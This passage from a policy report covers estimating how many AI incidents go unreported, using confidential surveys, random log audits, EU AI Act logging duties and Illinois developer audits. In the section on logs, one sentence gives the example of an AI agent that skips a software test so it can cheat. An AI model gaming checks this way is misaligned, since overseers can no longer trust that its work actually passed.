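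ASRS received about 400 reports a month at first and 8,841 a month in 2023. The increase doesn't show that incidents became 22 times as common, and it is weak evidence that confidentiality works, because other things changed too. Airlines now forward most reports electronically (107,100 of the 126,000 aviation reports expected in a year, according to NASA's *Supporting Statement*). Reports also fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, presumably because the pandemic grounded so many flights. The FAA warns against using the reports to determine trends, since many people never file one, and NASA's *ASRS Database Online* cautions that nobody verifies what the reports describe.

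NASA predicts that ending the protections would cause a significant loss of safety data. This is plausible, but NASA runs the system and made the prediction in a request for permission to continue it.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) collects reports from individuals, not businesses. A pilot mainly fears losing a license, while a company also fears lawsuits, so a statistical agency would have to promise to keep survey answers out of court as well as away from regulators. The promise need not excuse the conduct itself, and a regulator that learned of an incident from a victim could still investigate.

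NASA also destroys the original reports after processing them, which protects pilots but makes it impossible to check a report against a record later. For the AI survey, the agency would need to keep respondents' names until it finished the audit and the next quarter's interview, but could delete them after that.

### Would a legal duty to answer help?

The evidence on whether mandatory reporting misses fewer incidents is weak. Reynard thought mandatory systems might collect more reports, but that these could be superficial because people would doubt how the authorities meant to use them. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, concluded that voluntary reporting in healthcare had missed incidents, and it recommended combining mandatory, voluntary and public reporting. But American hospitals that had to report certain events to their states rarely did so, mostly because they had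 not identified the events, a problem that a duty to report cannot fix.

An agency could test whether mandatory surveys and the threat of an audit improve reporting. It could make the survey mandatory for a random half of organizations, and tell some that they had a one-in-five chance of an audit and others that the chance was one in 50. Organizations under pressure might report more doubtful cases, so the agency would need the audits to check whether a group with a higher count had also reported a larger share of its real incidents.

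### A worked audit

The agency would pick the 100 organizations after all the answers had arrived, so that nobody could prepare. It would include organizations that reported no incidents, since some of them will have missed every incident they had. Auditors who had not seen the answers would search each organization's logs for the quarter and then compare what they found with its answers.

Suppose they find 50 incidents, of which the organizations had reported 20. The survey's sensitivity is then 20/50, or 40%. Its standard error is

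√(0.4 × 0.6 / 50) ≈ 0.07

which gives a 95% range of roughly 26% to 54%. If all 1,000 organizations together reported 300 incidents, the estimated total is

300 / 0.40 = 750

The ends of the range for sensitivity correspond to totals of about 1,130 and 560.

Scaling up from the audited organizations gives a different estimate, however. If 100 random organizations had 50 incidents in their logs, 1,000 should have about 500, not 750. The estimates differ because the 1,000 organizations filed 300 reports, or 30 per hundred, but only 20 reports from the audited hundred matched an incident in the logs.

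Perhaps the audited organizations filed only 20 reports because they happened to have a quiet quarter. In that case 750 is the better estimate, because it draws on reports from all 1,000. But if they filed 30 reports and ten matched nothing in the logs, the estimate depends on what those ten were:

| The ten unmatched reports | Real reports among the 300 | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| All false | 200 | 500 |
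| Half false | 250 | 625 |
| All real, but absent from the logs | 300 | 750 |

A false report might describe an event from an earlier quarter or one that did not involve AI. A real incident might be missing from the logs because it happened on an employee's phone.

The 750 in the last row also assumes that organizations report 40% of the incidents missing from their logs, the same share as for logged incidents. The ten unmatched reports would then represent 25 incidents per hundred organizations, which gives 75 when added to the 50 in the logs. If organizations report only 20% of unlogged incidents, the ten reports represent 50, and the estimated total rises to 1,000. Auditors should therefore follow up every unmatched report by asking for emails, complaints or other evidence, and should search the same sources for incidents that appear in neither the logs nor the survey.

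### When one organization misses everything

The range of 560 to 1,130 treats each incident as if the organization reported or missed it independently. But a manager who has never heard of an AI system will miss all its incidents. Statisticians allow for such clustering by multiplying the variance by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of incidents per affected organization and ρ measures how alike the outcomes within an organization are, from 0 (no more than chance) to 1 (it reports all its incidents or none).

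Suppose the 50 incidents came from ten organizations, five from each, and ρ is 0.5. The variance triples, the range for sensitivity widens to 16% to 64%, and the range for the estimated total becomes about 470 to 1,820. With only ten organizations, even these ranges are probably too narrow.

Auditing 400 organizations instead of 100 would bring the range back to about 580 to 1,060, if those organizations had 200 incidents with the same clustering. Reading another nine months of logs at the original ten would help far less, because the same managers would probably miss the same kinds of incident.

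The auditors could check the answers about AI use against licenses and network logs at the same time, then correct the reported share with the formula for yes-or-no questions. All these figures describe only the organizations that took part. An estimate for a whole country would also have to account for sampling error and for organizations that refused the survey or the audit.

### Which logs will exist

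An audit of this kind needs organizations to keep logs, and the EU's AI Act will require some of them to. High-risk AI systems will have to be capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime (European Commission, *Article 12*). Deployers, the organizations that use these systems, will have to keep the logs under their control for at least six months (European Commission, *Article 26*), as will the companies that provide the systems (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*). The duties were due to begin in August 2026, but a July amendment postponed the rules for many high-risk systems to December 2027 and for others to 2028 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026).

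Keeping logs for six months is just long enough for a quarterly survey. If an incident happens on January 2, the organization may delete the log on July 2. It would answer the survey in April, leaving auditors May and June to look. By the time a yearly survey arrived the following January, organizations could have deleted all their logs from the first half of the year. Anthropic took about seven months to find its January break-in, and a company that kept its transcripts for only six months would have deleted them by then.

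The duties also do not cover AI systems outside the high-risk category, and if a supplier holds the logs, the deployer may have nothing to show an auditor. Logs alone may not explain an incident. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, argue that investigators also need documentation of the system, information about the tools an agent could use, and sometimes the agent's written reasoning. For example, a log of actions could show that an agent skipped a software test, while its reasoning might reveal that it did so to cheat.

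### What Illinois's audits could add

Starting in 2028, Illinois will require audits of large AI developers, but not of the far more numerous organizations that use their models. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer cannot make payment depend on the result. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) confirms that the audit covers only the act's section on safety frameworks, although Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as covering the whole act.

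The auditor must judge whether the developer has "substantially complied", and a developer could pass that test without anyone learning what share of incidents it had missed. But the audit report must also describe the audit's methods and the kind of information the auditor reviewed. An auditor could therefore draw a random sample of logs and publish how many records it examined, how many incidents it found, and how many of those the developer had already identified.

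A reporting law could require those numbers directly. It could also require a developer with no incidents to confirm this every quarter, which would give the auditor a definite claim to test. NHTSA required companies to file such confirmations monthly until 2025.

### Privacy, trade secrets and cost

Logs contain customers' personal details and employees' private questions, and keeping them longer increases the damage if someone steals them. The AI Act allows for this by making its six-month minimum for keeping logs subject to data protection law. Datenschutz notizen's *AI logging under the EU AI Act* still calls the minimum a "legal baseline" for deciding how long to keep data. Auditors can limit the intrusion by reading logs on the company's premises and taking away only counts. Employees who know their employer keeps every prompt may use AI on their own phones instead, which is a harder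 problem to solve. Barring managers from using the audit logs to discipline staff would reduce that incentive.

Developers can raise a similar objection about trade secrets. The Illinois General Assembly responded by letting them restrict copying and note-taking and require auditors to work on site. Developers may also redact the published report, and DLA Piper points out that no state body has an explicit right to see the full version. These limits make an auditor's mistakes harder to catch, but a second auditor could repeat part of the work on site. Totals such as "50 found, 20 reported" should reveal little to a competitor, so the case for redacting them is weak.

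Some organizations would spend more staff time than others. NASA allows 30 minutes for an ASRS report. If each informant in the AI survey also needed 30 minutes, two people at each of 1,250 organizations would spend a total of 1,250 hours a quarter. If an audit took two working days of staff time, 100 audits would add 1,600 hours, all at the 100 audited organizations.

Two days is a much greater burden for a firm with five employees than for a bank, and small firms may not have the records. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* lists proof of log retention among the things such firms are likely to lack. The EU has responded to the burden of its law partly by extending support to somewhat larger companies, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). The survey agency could pay small firms for their time, or ask their suppliers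 to export the logs with the firms' permission.

The agency could also audit fewer small organizations, though this would make its estimate less precise. Suppose the survey covers 500 small and 500 large organizations, and the agency audits 20 small ones and 80 large ones. Each incident found at a small organization then represents 25 incidents, and each one found at a large organization represents about six. One small organization with four incidents would add 100 to the estimated total.

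### Keeping the series comparable

Better reporting can make AI look more dangerous even as AI becomes safer. Suppose that incidents fall from 750 a quarter to 600, while the share that organizations report rises from 40% to 60%. Organizations would then report 360 incidents instead of 300, an increase of 20%. A minister who saw only the reports might wrongly conclude that a safety policy had failed.

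Repeating the audit every year would help separate the two effects, because the agency could divide each year's confirmed reports by that year's sensitivity. But with only 50 incidents in each audit, the estimates would be too uncertain to show a drop of one fifth.

When the agency changes the questionnaire, it should run the old and new versions side by side and assign organizations to them at random, much as Lynn and colleagues assigned people to interviewing methods. The Census Bureau switched all firms to its new AI question at once, so others had to infer how much of the jump in reported AI use came from the new wording. If 500 organizations report 150 incidents on the old form and another 500 report 225 on the new one, analysts can multiply the earlier figures by 1.5 to compare them with later ones.

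That factor is uncertain too. If incidents occur independently, its 95% range is about 1.2 to 1.8 after one quarter and 1.35 to 1.66 after four. Clustering would widen both ranges. The factor may also be less accurate for older figures. For example, a list that reminds firms about chatbots would have made little difference in 2020, when few firms used them.

Regulators cannot easily assign companies to different laws at random, but they can record which criterion each report met. If California lowered its damage threshold from $1 billion to $10 million, reports would increase immediately. If each report stated the estimated damage, analysts could still count the incidents above $1 billion and compare that count with those from earlier years.
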